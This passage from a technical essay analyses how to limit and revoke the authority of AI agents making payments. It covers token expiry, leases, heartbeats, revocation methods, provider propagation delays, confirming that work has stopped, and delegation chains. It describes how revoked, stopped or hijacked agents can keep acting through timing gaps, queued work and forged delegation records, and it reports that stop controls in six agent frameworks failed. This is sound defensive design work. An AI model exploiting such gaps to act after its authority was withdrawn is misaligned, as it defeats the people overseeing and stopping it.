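The party that renews the token must also have access to the answers. In Niyikiza's scheme, an agent can issue narrower tokens to other agents without contacting the authorization server. The draft suggests that the first token should cover the whole task and that the token for a tool call should last about as long as that call. Suppose the accounting agent holds a one-hour token and issues one-minute tokens to the invoice agent. If the accounting agent stops issuing them, the invoice agent loses its authority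 within about a minute. But if Ana withdraws her permission and the accounting agent hasn't been told or ignores the withdrawal, it can keep issuing tokens until its own expires at 10:00.

MCP's guidance concerns whether a client gets a refresh token. *OIDC-Flavored Refresh Token Guidance* (Dawson, 2026), a proposal that MCP's maintainers have accepted, reports that major clients, including Cursor, Claude and VS Code, did not explicitly ask for one. Some authorization servers issue a refresh token only if the client requests a scope called `offline_access`, so users of those clients might have to log in repeatedly.

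Under the guidance, a client that wants refresh tokens and can store them securely should declare that it supports them. If the authorization server lists `offline_access`, the client may request it, but the authorization server can still decline. The tool's server should not ask for this scope, because no tool needs the client to have a refresh token. If it did, clients that request every scope a server lists would ask for long-lived access by default.

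Dawson warns that clients describe themselves, so a malicious one can claim support for refresh tokens to get long-lived access. Authorization servers may add checks, such as a list of approved domains. But the proposal leaves the rules for issuing refresh tokens to the existing OAuth and OpenID Connect standards and doesn't specify what a server should re-examine at each renewal, so a server can follow the guidance and still renew tokens without re-examining anything.

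### Leases

Designers of distributed file systems faced a similar choice between fresh information and server load in the 1980s. A workstation with a local copy of a file could check with the server before every read that the copy was current, or it could skip the check and risk reading an old version. *Leases* (Gray and Cheriton, 1989) proposed granting the workstation a lease, which gives its holder specified rights for a limited time. With a ten-second lease, the workstation can read its copy for ten seconds without checking. Anyone who wants to change the file has to wait until the leaseholder consents or the lease expires.

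Because the change waits, no leaseholder reads an outdated file. With an ordinary access token, however, Ana's withdrawal may appear complete while the token still works. A system that relies on expiry could similarly report the withdrawal as pending and tell her how late the agent could still pay.

Gray and Cheriton also calculated how long a lease should be. If a client makes *R* reads per second and its lease effectively lasts *t* seconds, each request to the server covers the read that prompted it and *Rt* further reads. The share of reads that need the server is therefore:

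```
1 / (1 + R·t)
```

In a trace from their own system, *R* was 0.864, so a ten-second lease cut this traffic to about 10% of its level without leases. Total server traffic was only 4.5% higher than with leases that never expire, so most of the saving came from the first few seconds of the lease. Agents that call a tool less often gain less. At one call every ten seconds, a ten-second lease only halves the number of checks, so an operator might reasonably prefer to check every call.

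Leases also handle clock error more cautiously than tokens do. The holder shortens the lease by an allowance for message delay and clock error, whereas a server with leeway accepts a token for a short time after it expires. Gray and Cheriton point out that a slow clock at the holder is dangerous because the holder may continue after the server considers the lease over, while a fast clock there only causes extra traffic. A payments tool could do the same by subtracting its clock allowance from `exp`. Some calls would then fail slightly early, and the client would have to renew its token and try again.

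A client can renew a lease early to avoid a delay on the next read, but it then keeps renewing needlessly while idle. The same is true of a host that renews an agent's token on a timer. If the host renews the token only when the agent has a call to make, a finished agent's authority expires without anyone having to report that the task is over.

### Heartbeat-bound credentials

Stopping an agent doesn't necessarily stop the agents it has started. If an operator shuts down the accounting agent, the invoice agent may continue with a valid token. Deochake (2026), in *Heartbeat-Bound Hierarchical Credentials*, makes a sub-agent's authority depend on regular signs of life from its parent:

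1. The parent signs a short message, the heartbeat, at a fixed interval Δ and sends it to its sub-agents. Each heartbeat contains the number of the current interval.
2. For each request, the sub-agent attaches a recent heartbeat and signs the combination with its own key.
3. The tool checks both signatures, confirms that the heartbeat comes from this sub-agent's parent, and tests its age.

The age test needs only the tool's clock. With *W* as the maximum age and ⌊ ⌋ meaning "round down", it is:

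```
⌊now / Δ⌋ − heartbeat number  ≤  W / Δ
```

Deochake recommends a heartbeat interval of 10 seconds and uses a maximum age of 30 seconds. The test measures age in whole intervals, so a heartbeat from the start of an interval stays valid for up to 40 seconds. If the tool's clock may be one second behind, the limit is 41 seconds. The longest delay he measured with these settings was 39.2 seconds.

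He also tried the scheme on five agents running GPT-4o-mini, with settings that gave a 20-second limit. After he stopped their parent, agents with ordinary one-hour tokens made 175 more tool calls in the 44.7 seconds he observed. Agents with heartbeats made 48 calls in 11.9 seconds and none after that. At the first group's rate, agents would make about 7,300 calls during the average exposure of a one-hour token and about 820 during that of a five-minute token. Heartbeats allowed far fewer calls, but 48 could still be expensive if each one made a payment.

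Deochake reports a 90-fold improvement over OAuth, based on comparing 40 seconds with the lifetime of a one-hour token that no one checks for revocation. Compared with a five-minute token, the improvement is 7.5-fold.

A tool can run the test without reaching the authorization server, but the sub-agents must keep receiving heartbeats. If delivery fails for 40 seconds, legitimate work stops too. Random losses matter less. In a simulation where 10% of heartbeats went missing, the tool wrongly refused 0.15% of requests. Having the parent sign three spare heartbeats in advance reduced this to 0.01%, but a sub-agent holding those spares could also continue for up to 30 seconds longer after the parent stops.

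A heartbeat shows that the parent is running, not that Ana still agrees. If she withdraws permission at 09:08 and the accounting agent keeps running, its heartbeats continue and the invoice agent can still pay. A hijacked parent can also keep signing. Deochake leaves detection to other tools and people, so the full exposure includes the time they take to notice the problem and stop the parent.

In the OAuth version of the scheme, tokens can have a nominal lifetime of 24 hours because the heartbeat is supposed to set the real limit. A tool that hasn't added the heartbeat test may ignore the extra fields and accept the token for the full 24 hours.

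### A payment that waits in a queue

So far, each payment has happened as soon as the tool accepted it. Suppose instead that the payments tool accepts the invoice agent's €180 payment at 09:14 and puts it in a queue. The agent's token expires at 09:15, and the payment reaches the front of the queue at 09:20.

There is a good case for checking the token only at acceptance, because the agent asked in time and the tool caused the delay. If the tool tested the token again at 09:20, the result would depend on how busy the queue was. Almost every queued payment would also fail if operators followed Niyikiza's advice to issue tokens that last about as long as one call. Operators would probably respond by issuing longer-lived tokens, which would increase the exposure for all the other calls. The accounting agent may also have told supplier B that the money was on its way.

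The earlier argument against one-time gating also supports checking credentials at execution, since Ana may withdraw her permission during the six-minute wait. A hijacked agent could also store authority in a queue by submitting a payment at 09:14 that is dated next month. If the tool checks only when it accepts the payment, no expiry time would stop it. *Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) requires a check against current authority when an action takes effect, even if the agent was offline or delayed. Otherwise, an agent that was offline when someone revoked its parent's authority could return with a stored permission that still looks valid.

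I think the case for checking at execution is stronger for payments, but the tool should recheck the grant, not the token's expiry. The token only had to be current when the agent made the request, whereas the grant has to be in force when the money moves. The grant must therefore state separate deadlines for the request and the payment, because "until 09:15" could mean either. For example, the accounting agent could have specified that the invoice agent must ask by 09:15 and the tool must pay by 09:30, which is still within Ana's limit of 10:00.

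| What happens after 09:14 | Check only at acceptance | Test the token again | Test the grant at execution |
|---|---|---|---|
| The payment reaches the front at 09:20 | pays | refuses | pays |
| Ana withdraws her permission at 09:17 | pays | refuses | refuses |
| The payment reaches the front only at 09:40 | pays | refuses | refuses |

The last column requires the tool to store more than the payment instruction. When it accepts the instruction, it should also record the supplier, account and amount, the grant that permits them, and the payment deadline. At 09:20, it should compare the payment with this record and test the grant in the same indivisible operation as the payment, as explained earlier. Otherwise, the software that empties the queue would pay using the tool's own access to the bank, no longer limited by Ana's permission.

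If the grant has only one expiry time, the safer reading is that both the request and the payment must happen before it. The tool should then hold the €180 payment at 09:20 and ask for new authority. This may delay Supplier B's payment, but the company can still pay a late invoice, whereas it may not be able to recover a payment Ana no longer wanted.

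## Revoking a credential before it expires

Suppose Ana withdraws her permission at 09:08. If the payments tool relies on expiry alone, the invoice agent can keep paying until the token expires at 09:15. To refuse the next call, the tool needs revocation information from outside the token. It can look up the token's status on every call, reuse earlier results for a while, download a list of revoked tokens, compare version numbers, or wait for a message from the authorization server. These methods differ in speed and traffic, and especially in what happens when the revocation information can't reach the tool.

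### Asking the authorization server

Richer (2015) standardized introspection in *OAuth 2.0 Token Introspection*. The tool sends the token and receives a field called `active`, which is true or false. For a revoked token, the reply is:

```
{ "active": false }
```

The server should not explain why a token is inactive, so that outsiders learn as little as possible about its records. The tool can't tell whether Ana revoked the token, it expired, or the server never issued it, but it must refuse the call in every case. The tool also has to authenticate itself to the server, because otherwise strangers could submit guessed tokens until one came back active.

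A reply of "true" is only as reliable as the server's checks. Richer requires the server to test everything that applies to the token, including revocation, but lets each server define exactly what "active" means. A server that records revoked tokens but not withdrawn grants could therefore report a token as active after Ana has withdrawn the permission behind it.

If the tool checks the token with the authorization server on every call, a revoked token works only for the moment between the server's reply and the payment, plus the time the revocation takes to reach all the server's machines. These checks put the load calculated earlier on the server, 1,000 queries a second for 10,000 agents that each make a call every ten seconds. An outage at the server also stops every payment.

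Richer allows the tool to cache a reply, but not beyond the token's expiry. With a 60-second cache, a token can keep working for up to another minute if Ana revokes it just after a query. The load falls to about 143 queries a second, according to Gray and Cheriton's formula for leases. During an outage, an agent whose token has a cached reply can also continue until that reply is a minute old.

This saving assumes that all of an agent's calls reach the same cache. The current Model Context Protocol lets any copy of a server answer any request, so an operator might run twenty copies of the payments tool, each with its own cache. Each copy would receive a call from a given agent only once every 200 seconds on average, so it would usually have no recent reply stored. The load would rise back to about 770 queries a second. The copies could also hold different replies, so an agent whose token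 was rejected by one copy might succeed by trying again. A cache that all the copies share avoids both problems.

### Lists and version numbers

With a revocation list, the authorization server publishes the identifiers of revoked tokens, and the tool downloads the list at intervals. With a download every minute, a revoked token works for up to a minute, plus the time the server takes to publish the new entry. Twenty copies of the tool make twenty downloads a minute, however many calls the agents make. The server can drop an entry once the token expires, so short token lifetimes keep the list short.

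The list names only the tokens to refuse, so an old list makes a recently revoked token look valid. An attacker who can block downloads of the list can then keep using a revoked token. The list therefore needs a signature and a date after which the tool must stop relying on it.

An attacker might also supply an older copy of the list. *VERA*, a system by Liu, Yu and Jiang (2026) for withdrawing single delegations, guards against this with its revocation log. Each signed checkpoint contains the number of entries, a hash of the whole history and a hash of the previous checkpoint. A tool that has seen 50 entries will reject a log with 49, or one whose 50 entries differ from those it has seen. The tool can't detect a 51st entry that nobody has delivered to it.

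Version numbers work on grants instead of individual tokens. The authorization server numbers each grant and copies the number into every token it issues under that grant. If Ana's grant is at version 4, revoking it raises the minimum to 5. The test is:

```
version in the token  ≥  minimum version for the grant
```

Raising the minimum once revokes every existing token from the grant, including any that the operator has lost track of. The revocation takes effect when the tool reads the new minimum. If the minimum is in the tool's own database, the tool can read it in the same atomic operation as the payment, and the revoked tokens stop working at once. If the tool keeps a copy of a minimum stored elsewhere, revoked tokens can keep working until that copy is updated.

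The minimum must also never go down. An operator who restored yesterday's backup could reset the minimum to 4 and revive every token Ana had revoked. *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents*, which calls these numbers epochs, requires them to survive crashes and never decrease. If Ana changes her mind again, the server should issue new tokens under the new number.

### Pushed events

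An authorization server can also send a message as soon as something changes. The Shared Signals Framework defines how a transmitter and a receiver set up a stream of signed messages. *OpenID Continuous Access Evaluation Profile 1.0* (CAEP) (Cappalli and Tulshibagwale, 2025) defines a set of event types for these messages. It became final in September 2025.

The `session-revoked` event reports a revocation. Another event, `token-claims-change`, gives new values for fields in a token, so the company could lower the invoice agent's limit from €200 to €100 without ending its work. An event can include both the time of the change and the time the transmitter issued the message, so a receiver can measure the delay between them. The delay is 168 seconds in the specification's first example, though the numbers there are only illustrative.

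*CAEP Interoperability Profile 1.0*, a draft by Tulshibagwale, Deshpande and Schreiber (2026), lists what products must support to work together. A receiver can have events pushed to it or poll for them, and polling is the default. The draft sets no deadline for delivery. Products must be able to name a person or account by email address, or by issuer and account identifier. That suits a company logging out a departing employee better than it suits Ana, who wants to stop one agent while staying logged in herself. A product with only the required formats could name the agent if the agent had its own account, as NIST recommends, but might have no way to name a single grant.

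Pushed events create little traffic, since each revocation needs only one message per receiver. However, a receiver can't tell a broken stream from one with no events to send, so the draft lets it request a verification event, which is a test message. The payments tool could request one every minute and switch to introspection, or refuse calls, if none arrived. A tool that didn't test the stream could miss a revocation and accept the token until it expired.

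With five-minute tokens, a revoked token would stay usable for at most about five minutes after a lost event. Microsoft chose longer lifetimes instead. It made pushed revocation generally available in its login service, Entra ID, in January 2022, more than three years before CAEP was final, according to Insinuator's *Token Theft in Microsoft Entra ID* (2026). Microsoft's *Continuous access evaluation* gives a lifetime of up to 28 hours for tokens in these sessions, compared with a default of one hour. Microsoft had tried shorter lifetimes and found that they made its services less reliable "without eliminating risks". Microsoft's *Resilience with continuous access evaluation* presents longer-lived tokens as a benefit of pushed revocation, since agents and users then depend less on a login service that may be down. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Entra ID Continuous Access Evaluation and Microsoft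 365* (2026) questions whether the longer lifetimes are a good thing. The doubt seems reasonable, because a service that missed an event might keep accepting a revoked token for more than a day.

The client also needs an update, because clients normally reuse a stored token until it expires and might keep sending one that has been refused early. Microsoft's services return a "claim challenge" with the refusal, which tells the client to ignore its stored token and request a new one. Entra ID then evaluates all its conditions again before issuing the new token.

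The table compares the methods for the same 10,000 agents, with twenty copies of the payments tool and one-minute intervals. The times leave out delays inside the authorization server.

| Method | Longest time a revoked token works | Load | When the news can't get through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Introspection on every call | from the reply to the payment | 1,000 queries a second | the tool refuses all calls |
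| Cached replies, shared by all copies | 1 minute | about 143 queries a second | calls continue for up to 1 minute |
| Revocation list | 1 minute, plus publication | 20 downloads a minute | calls continue until the list is too old |
| Version number in the tool's database | no time, if the tool reads it with the payment | one extra read per call | the tool can't pay without its database |
| Pushed events | the delivery time | one message per copy for each revocation | calls continue until the tool notices or the token expires |

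### Delays at large providers

At a large provider, a permission change has to reach many machines, which can take longer than the one-minute intervals above. Google Cloud's *Access change propagation* gives typical and possible delays for each kind of change, and Microsoft gives upper limits. Sonrai Security's *Fighting Eventual Consistency-Based Persistence* puts the delay at a few seconds for Amazon's cloud.

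Aikido Security measured how long Google API keys, which are simple bearer credentials, keep working after deletion. In each of ten trials, its researchers created a key, deleted it, and sent three to five requests a second until none had succeeded for several minutes. Help Net Security's *Deleted Google API keys keep working for up to 23 minutes* reports a median delay of about 16 minutes.

| Change | Delay | Basis | Reported by |
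|---|---|---|---|
| Permission change at AWS | a few seconds | general description | Sonrai Security |
| Deleted Google service account key | about 5 seconds | measured | Aikido Security |
| Deleted Gemini API key of the new type | about 1 minute | measured | Aikido Security |
| Google Cloud policy change | typically 2 minutes, possibly 7 or longer | documented | Google Cloud |
| Disabled account or revoked session at Microsoft | near real time, but up to 15 minutes | documented | Microsoft |
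| Deleted Google API key | median about 16 minutes, at most 23 | measured | Help Net Security |
| Google Cloud group change | typically several minutes, possibly hours or longer | documented | Google Cloud |
| Microsoft group or access policy change | up to 1 day | documented | Microsoft |

The three measured credentials all belong to Google, so the provider's size can't explain why one takes 23 minutes to revoke and another five seconds. How a company revokes access matters at least as much as which provider it chooses. Group changes are particularly slow, and Google Cloud says removing someone from a group generally takes longer than adding them. A company that may need to stop an agent quickly should therefore give it permissions directly, not through a group. For administrators who can't wait for a group change, Microsoft recommends revoking the user's session, which would also interrupt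 the user's other work.

Microsoft has been slower to revoke access for non-human accounts, which many agents use, than for people. Collab365 Spaces' *Risky Entra apps can lose access tokens within minutes* (2026) reports that some of these accounts can now lose access to Microsoft Graph, the programming interface to Microsoft 365 data, within minutes. Previously, they kept access until their tokens expired after 60 to 90 minutes. The client has to request the feature, which also has licensing limits.

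Cache time and propagation delay add up. Liu and colleagues suggest a budget for the calls that an agent can still make, where *v* is the number of calls per second, *TTL* is the cache time and δ is the propagation delay:

```
calls after revocation = v × (TTL + δ)
```

If an agent makes a payment every ten seconds, a one-minute cache and Google Cloud's typical two-minute delay could let it make 18 more payments after revocation. With a seven-minute delay, it could make 48.

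### Tokens, grants and unfinished work

*OAuth 2.0 Token Revocation* (Lodderstedt, Dronia and Scurtescu, 2013) defines a standard request for revoking a token. The authorization server accepts this request only from the client that received the token, so the accounting agent's host can use it, but Ana has to withdraw her grant another way, such as on a settings page.

A host giving up its access completely should revoke the refresh token. The server should then invalidate the access tokens from the same grant, if it supports this. If the host revokes only an access token, the server may leave the refresh token working, and anyone who holds it could obtain a new access token. In either case, a tool that checks signatures without contacting the server still accepts the old access token. Lodderstedt and colleagues noted in 2013 that no standard existed for notifying the tool of a revocation,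 but servers can now do this by pushing events to it.

The server returns status 200 both when it has revoked a token and when the submitted token was invalid. A script that sends a mistyped token therefore receives a 200 even though the real token still works. If the server returns status 503, the client must assume the token still exists and try again later.

Withdrawing the grant goes further because it can end every token issued under that grant, but it may not stop work that has already begun. Zhu and Wang give a counterexample in *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents*, adapted here to Ana's payments. At 09:07, the invoice agent reserves €180 at the bank and queues a message asking another program to complete the payment. At 09:08, the company cancels the task, revokes the token and shuts down the agent's process, and all three steps succeed. At 09:12, the other program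 reads the message and completes the payment from the reservation, which doesn't require the token.

| What the company observes | What it establishes | What can still cause a payment |
|---|---|---|
| The service accepts the cancellation | the service has received the request | work that it had already started |
| The authorization server revokes the token | that token is no longer valid | other tokens derived from it, and accepted jobs |
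| The process ends | one program has stopped | queued messages, timers and sub-agents elsewhere |

Cancelling a task in the Model Context Protocol is only a request to stop, so an acknowledgement doesn't prove that the work has stopped. A company can't rely on the stop controls in its agent framework either. *Stop Means Stop* tested approval pauses, cancellations and timeouts in six open-source frameworks and found that none reliably prevented actions from taking effect. The tests used no language model, because the failures come from the frameworks' own control flow. The main flaw didn't surface in ordinary customer-service tasks, so everyday failures are probably rarer than the tests alone suggest.

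In the tests, an external gate blocked every violation and still let legitimate actions through, adding about one millisecond per write. Its protection depends on complete mediation, meaning that every action must pass through the gate. If that holds, a refusal by the gate prevents the payment even if the framework fails to stop the agent.

### Confirming that the work has stopped

Zhu and Wang propose a procedure for establishing that a revoked grant can't cause any new effect at a known set of services. They call this state root-scoped quiescence, where the root is the original source of authority, in this case Ana's grant. Suppose her grant is at epoch 4:

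1. The authorization server retires epoch 4 and moves to epoch 5. In the same operation, it fixes the list of services to check and the list of messages already sent under epoch 4. Nobody can now issue or delegate authority under the old epoch, but a payment on its way can still succeed.
2. Each service puts up a fence, a stored rule that refuses any further action under epoch 4. It also signs a receipt for each outstanding or newly accepted action that got through before the fence was in place.
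3. The system accounts for every message in transit. Each message has a unique identifier and must reach a recorded end: a listed service accepted it, a fence rejected it, or it expired.
4. A verifier combines signed reports from all the services and gives a verdict.

The third step is necessary because two accurate reports can still hide a payment. One service may report that it has nothing waiting to go out, just before it sends a message to a second service. The second may report that nothing has arrived, just before it accepts that message. Neither report mentions the message, although it may still lead to a payment. The verifier therefore compares the identifiers themselves:

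```
messages sent under epoch 4 = messages with a recorded end
```

Comparing totals wouldn't be enough, because a lost message and a duplicate of another would cancel out.

There are three possible verdicts:

- *Quiescent*: every listed service has a fence, and the evidence accounts for all the old work and messages.
- *Not quiescent*: the evidence shows that something can still act under the old epoch, or already has acted after a fence went up.
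- *Indeterminate*: evidence is missing, outdated or contradictory, and there is no proof of live work.

Waiting never turns either of the last two verdicts into the first. If the bank offers no way to query a payment, block it or know when it expires, the verdict stays indeterminate, because a bank that has dropped the payment looks the same from outside as one that is about to make it. Indeterminate verdicts will probably be common, since the procedure requires more of services than an ordinary cancellation does. A quiescent verdict doesn't reverse anything, so a payment that the bank accepted before its fence was in place remains paid.

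Zhu and Wang tested the procedure with 17 cases. In each of the main comparisons, a program had scheduled an action before anyone tried to stop it. The action still went through in both cases that used only a cancellation and in the one case that retired the epoch without a fence. The service rejected it in both cases that used a fence. It also rejected the action after a restart and when a second process tried to act on outdated data. All 17 cases ended as predicted, and a separately written checker confirmed the results. The checker also rejected all 44 records that the researchers had deliberately altered.

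The same action was already waiting in every version, so the difference in results comes from the fence. But the suite ran without any real bank, queue or authorization server, and its actions were harmless records in a test program. The researchers chose the cases to cover particular failures, so 17 out of 17 isn't a success rate. Even in a random sample of 17 shutdowns, 17 successes would be consistent with a failure rate of up to about 16%. The broader guarantee rests on proofs, which assume that the list of services is complete and that each service enforces its fence and reports accurately.

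### Agents with more than one source of authority

Suppose the purchasing agent of Ana's colleague Omar has also authorized the invoice agent to pay supplier B, and the invoice agent uses a currency agent. If Ana's accounting agent withdraws its delegation, the simplest rule is to revoke everything downstream. That would stop the invoice agent, the currency agent and Omar's payments, although Omar hasn't withdrawn anything.

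Liu and colleagues treat each delegation as an edge, an arrow from one agent to another in a graph. VERA revokes a single edge, and an agent loses its authority only if every path to it from a trusted source used that edge. With *G* as the graph and *e* as the withdrawn edge, the rule is:

```
agents that lose authority = reach(G) − reach(G without e)
```

Here *reach* means the set of agents with at least one valid path from a source such as Ana or Omar, and the minus sign removes the agents that still have such a path after the revocation.

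| Withdrawn delegation to the invoice agent | Agents stopped by revoking everything downstream | Agents stopped by VERA |
|---|---|---|
| From the accounting agent | invoice agent, currency agent | none |
| From the purchasing agent | invoice agent, currency agent | none |
| From both at once | invoice agent, currency agent | invoice agent, currency agent |

A careless implementation can get the last row wrong. If the system works out each withdrawal separately and merges the results, it stops nobody, although both agents have lost every path. In a test on randomly generated graphs with many shared agents, this method missed at least one agent in about 21% of 39,991 batches. Companies often revoke in batches after a security incident, when such a mistake would do the most harm.

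A different error occurs when a company follows delegations only within its own systems. If another company runs the currency agent, the revocation may never reach it. VERA lets a service in either company use signed evidence to check which agents keep their authority. The evidence includes a valid delegation path for each agent that keeps its authority, and a complete list of accepted delegations for each agent that loses it. The company that runs the agent signs this list, so nobody can hide a delegation that is still valid. Verifying the evidence for 2,000 agents took 464 milliseconds, but a service does this only once per revocation and uses the stored result on later calls.

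Liu and colleagues ran 25 combinations of workflow and input in LangGraph, and 13 contained an agent with more than one source of delegation. Revoking everything downstream was correct for only 35.7% of 1,960 single withdrawals. They wrote the workflows themselves, so these results don't show how often the problem arises in practice. They also examined 28 applications by other developers and found a component with several predecessors in 31 of 47 graphs. But those graphs show the order in which components run, which is weak evidence that the components hold separate permissions.

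VERA's rule is correct only if either delegation is sufficient on its own. If the company requires both Ana and Omar to approve a payment, withdrawing either approval must stop the payment. The system also has to apply the rule to each permission separately. If Omar's purchasing agent had allowed payments only up to €100, the invoice agent could keep working after Ana withdrew her delegation, but it could not make the €180 payment.

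The invoice agent may also have unfinished work that it began under Ana's authority. Under Zhu and Wang's procedure, this work can continue only if the system moves it to Omar's authority in one indivisible step. The system must confirm that his grant is current and covers the same remaining operation, and must record the change. This prevents the agent from continuing under authority that has ended, but it doesn't determine whether the payment should go ahead. If Ana withdrew her permission because the invoice was a duplicate, Omar's grant might still cover a payment that the company doesn't want to make.

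Preserving the invoice agent's authority is also risky if the withdrawal happened because someone had hijacked the accounting agent. The invoice agent might already be following malicious instructions with a valid credential. *Agent-ZTA* (Khan and Syed, 2026) separates the authority an agent has received from the part it may currently use. A security alert about the accounting agent would restrict what the invoice agent could do on that branch of the work, without revoking its credential or affecting its work for Omar. If the enforcement point lacked current information about the branch, it would refuse the call by default. Khan and Syed illustrate the model with worked examples, not experiments, and the model depends on another system to detect the hijacking and raise the alert.

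## Checking a delegation chain

The payments tool can restrict the invoice agent in response to an alert about the accounting agent only if it can trace the invoice agent's authority back to the accounting agent. The tool also needs evidence that the accounting agent didn't pass on more authority than it had. OAuth has a standard way to record who delegated to whom, but that record doesn't show whether the limits narrowed with each delegation.

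### What a record of delegation proves

*OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Jones, 2020) defines how a client trades one token for another, and distinguishes impersonation from delegation. If an agent impersonates a user, Ana, it gets a token that identifies only her, so a payments tool can't tell whether Ana or the agent is making the call. With delegation, the agent keeps its own identity and the token identifies both of them.

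To record a delegation, the client sends the authorization server two tokens. The subject token identifies Ana, and the actor token identifies the invoice agent. The server validates each token, applies its own policy and returns a new token that names both parties. If the client leaves out the actor token, the result is impersonation. After two delegations, the new token could contain these fields:

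```
{
  "sub": "ana",
  "scope": "payments:create",
  "act": {
    "sub": "invoice-agent",
    "act": { "sub": "accounting-agent" }
  }
}
```

The outer `act` field identifies the current actor, and the `act` field nested inside it identifies the previous one. When the payments tool decides whether to allow a call, it may consider the current actor but must ignore earlier ones, which Jones calls "informational only".

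The actor fields contain identities but not limits. Suppose the accounting agent may pay up to €500, but a mistake in the authorization server's policy gives the invoice agent a limit of €5,000. The actor record would be the same if the limit were a correct €200. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Delegation Chain for OAuth 2.0*, point out that a service sees the final scope but can't tell whether the agents in between narrowed or expanded it. Jones allows the server to issue a narrower token but doesn't require it to.

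The history can also be wrong. The server has to validate both tokens, but the standard doesn't require it to check that they belong to the same task. A compromised agent could combine Ana's token from one task with an actor token from another, and the server would then sign a record of a delegation that nobody made. The optional `may_act` field can list who may act for Ana. It would stop an unlisted agent, but not a listed agent whose token came from the wrong task.

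Token Exchange doesn't tie the new token closely to the old one either. If the company revokes the accounting agent's token, the invoice agent's token keeps working unless the server has its own rule for that case.

A tool that needs proof of attenuation can therefore either trust the authorization server to have compared the limits or obtain every grant in the chain and compare the limits itself.

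### The issuer makes the narrower token

In the first design, the accounting agent asks the authorization server for a token that lets the invoice agent pay supplier B up to €200 until 09:15. The server checks that the request is no wider than Ana's grant, then signs the new token. *DAAP* (Kumar, 2026) uses Token Exchange this way. Dantuluri and Sundi's broker also issues each narrower token itself, which kept a compromised sub-agent within its assigned task.

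Liu, Zhu and colleagues add evidence for the payments tool to check. Their token contains a list of delegation records, each with the scope at that step and the authorization server's signature. Each scope must be equal to or narrower than the one before. The delegating agent can also sign the record, so that the server can't invent a delegation on its own and the agent can't later deny having made one. This second signature is optional, and without it the tool has to rely on the server's signature alone.

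Because the server takes part in every delegation, it can also pause one to ask for Ana's approval. In the same draft, the server can return an `interaction_required` response when an agent delegates to an unfamiliar agent or requests a high-risk operation. The agent then opens a page where Ana reviews the delegation, and retries its request afterward. This could lead to the stream of approval requests that NIST warns about, so the company would have to choose carefully which delegations she must review.

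### The holder makes the narrower token

In the second design, the accounting agent narrows its own token without contacting anyone. Macaroons, a token format from 2014, do this with HMAC, a keyed hash that only someone with the key can compute. Each result, or tag, becomes the key for the next restriction:

```
tag₀ = HMAC(root key, token identifier)
tag₁ = HMAC(tag₀, "suppliers A, B, C; up to €500; until 10:00")
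tag₂ = HMAC(tag₁, "supplier B; up to €200; until 09:15")
```

The authorization server gives the accounting agent the first restriction and *tag₁*. The accounting agent adds the second restriction, computes *tag₂*, and gives the invoice agent both restrictions but only the new tag. The invoice agent can add a third restriction in the same way. It can't remove the second, because that would require *tag₁*, which it can't compute from *tag₂*. The payments tool starts from the root key, recomputes the tags and checks that the call satisfies every restriction.

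Asor (2026), in *Verifiable Attenuated Delegation for AI Agent Chains*, notes that every service that verifies a macaroon holds the root key, which can also create macaroons. A company could accept this risk for its own payments tool, but probably not for a supplier's. Macaroons also have no built-in proof of possession, so anyone who steals a copy can use it.

Biscuit, a later format, uses public-key signatures, so a service can verify a token without being able to issue one. Holders can still narrow their tokens offline. However, the service must run a logic engine to evaluate the token's rules, and Niyikiza notes that Biscuits commonly serve as bearer credentials.

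The argument constraints and time limits described earlier come from Niyikiza's own format, the Attenuating Authorization Token (AAT). Each AAT contains the public key of the agent that holds it. To delegate, the accounting agent writes a new token with the invoice agent's public key and narrower limits, then signs it with its own private key. The invoice agent presents both tokens when it makes a payment, and the payments tool needs only the authorization server's public key to verify them. *OAuth 2.0 Delegated Authorization* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a very similar chain.

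The table compares AATs with tokens that the authorization server issues at each step.

| | Issuer makes each token | Holder makes each token (AATs) |
|---|---|---|
| Availability | no new delegations while the server is down | agents can delegate without the server |
| Revocation | the server knows every token and can refuse to issue more | the server doesn't know the later tokens, and the draft leaves revocation out |
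| Visibility to the issuer | every delegation | only the original grant |
| Key handling | the server signs, and agents need a way to identify themselves | every agent that delegates needs its own signing key |

Availability matters most when tokens are short-lived. If every agent gets a new token for each call, the authorization server has to handle as many requests as it would if every call required introspection. With AATs, the agents sign those tokens themselves.

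The issuer has less of an advantage in revocation than the table suggests. Each AAT chain includes the identifier of Ana's original grant, so a payments tool with a revocation list can refuse every token derived from that grant by checking for one entry. With ordinary Token Exchange, somebody has to keep track of which tokens came from which. Asor gives each token a reference to a status list, which the tool can store and check offline.

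The chain exposes every delegation to the payments tool, which can be a drawback. If an outside company runs the tool, that company can learn which agents Ana's company uses, what they are allowed to do and how they divide the work.

A delegation chain can also be too large to send in a header. Niyikiza puts a typical token at 1 to 4 KB, so a chain of three would be 3 to 12 KB. Many web servers limit headers to 4 to 8 KB, and the draft advises sending chains in the request body. The Model Context Protocol requires clients to send the access token in a header, so using AATs with it would probably require an extension to the protocol.

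For Ana's company, the issuer design looks better because the payments tool and the authorization server belong to the same organisation, and a central record helps with both revocation and audits. The holder design suits agents that work across several companies, or that delegate too often to involve a server each time. Asor treats the two designs as complementary. When revocation must take effect at once, it lets agents issue and use their tokens through an online delegation server.

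### Six rules for an AAT chain

A chain of AATs is valid only if it satisfies six rules, which the draft calls invariants. In simplified form, with the parent as the earlier token and the child as the one derived from it, they are:

```
1. Delegation authority   child.issuer = fingerprint(parent.holder_key)
2. Depth                  child.depth = parent.depth + 1
                          child.depth ≤ child.max_depth ≤ parent.max_depth
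3. Lifetime               child.exp ≤ parent.exp
                          child.iat ≥ parent.iat
4. Capability             calls(child) ⊆ calls(parent)
5. Cryptographic linkage  child.parent_hash = SHA-256(parent's signed content)
6. Proof of possession    the call's signature verifies
                          under the last token's holder_key
```

Under the delegation authority rule, only a token's holder can create a child token from it. A stranger who copies the accounting agent's token can't sign a child token, because the signature has to match the key in that token.

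The depth rule limits how many times agents can pass authority on. The root token, which the authorization server signs, has depth 0, and each child token is one level deeper than its parent. A holder can lower the maximum but never raise it. Asor recommends a low maximum, such as 5. Niyikiza warns against setting it too low, because an agent that can't delegate properly may share its own broad token instead.

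The lifetime rule rejects a child credential that expires after its parent. It also rejects one whose issue time is earlier than its parent's, which would suggest a wrong clock or a forgery.

The capability rule requires the parent to permit every call the child permits. The enforcement point can't test every possible call, so it compares the constraints by type. The table gives examples.

| Parent's constraint | Child's constraint | Result |
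|---|---|---|
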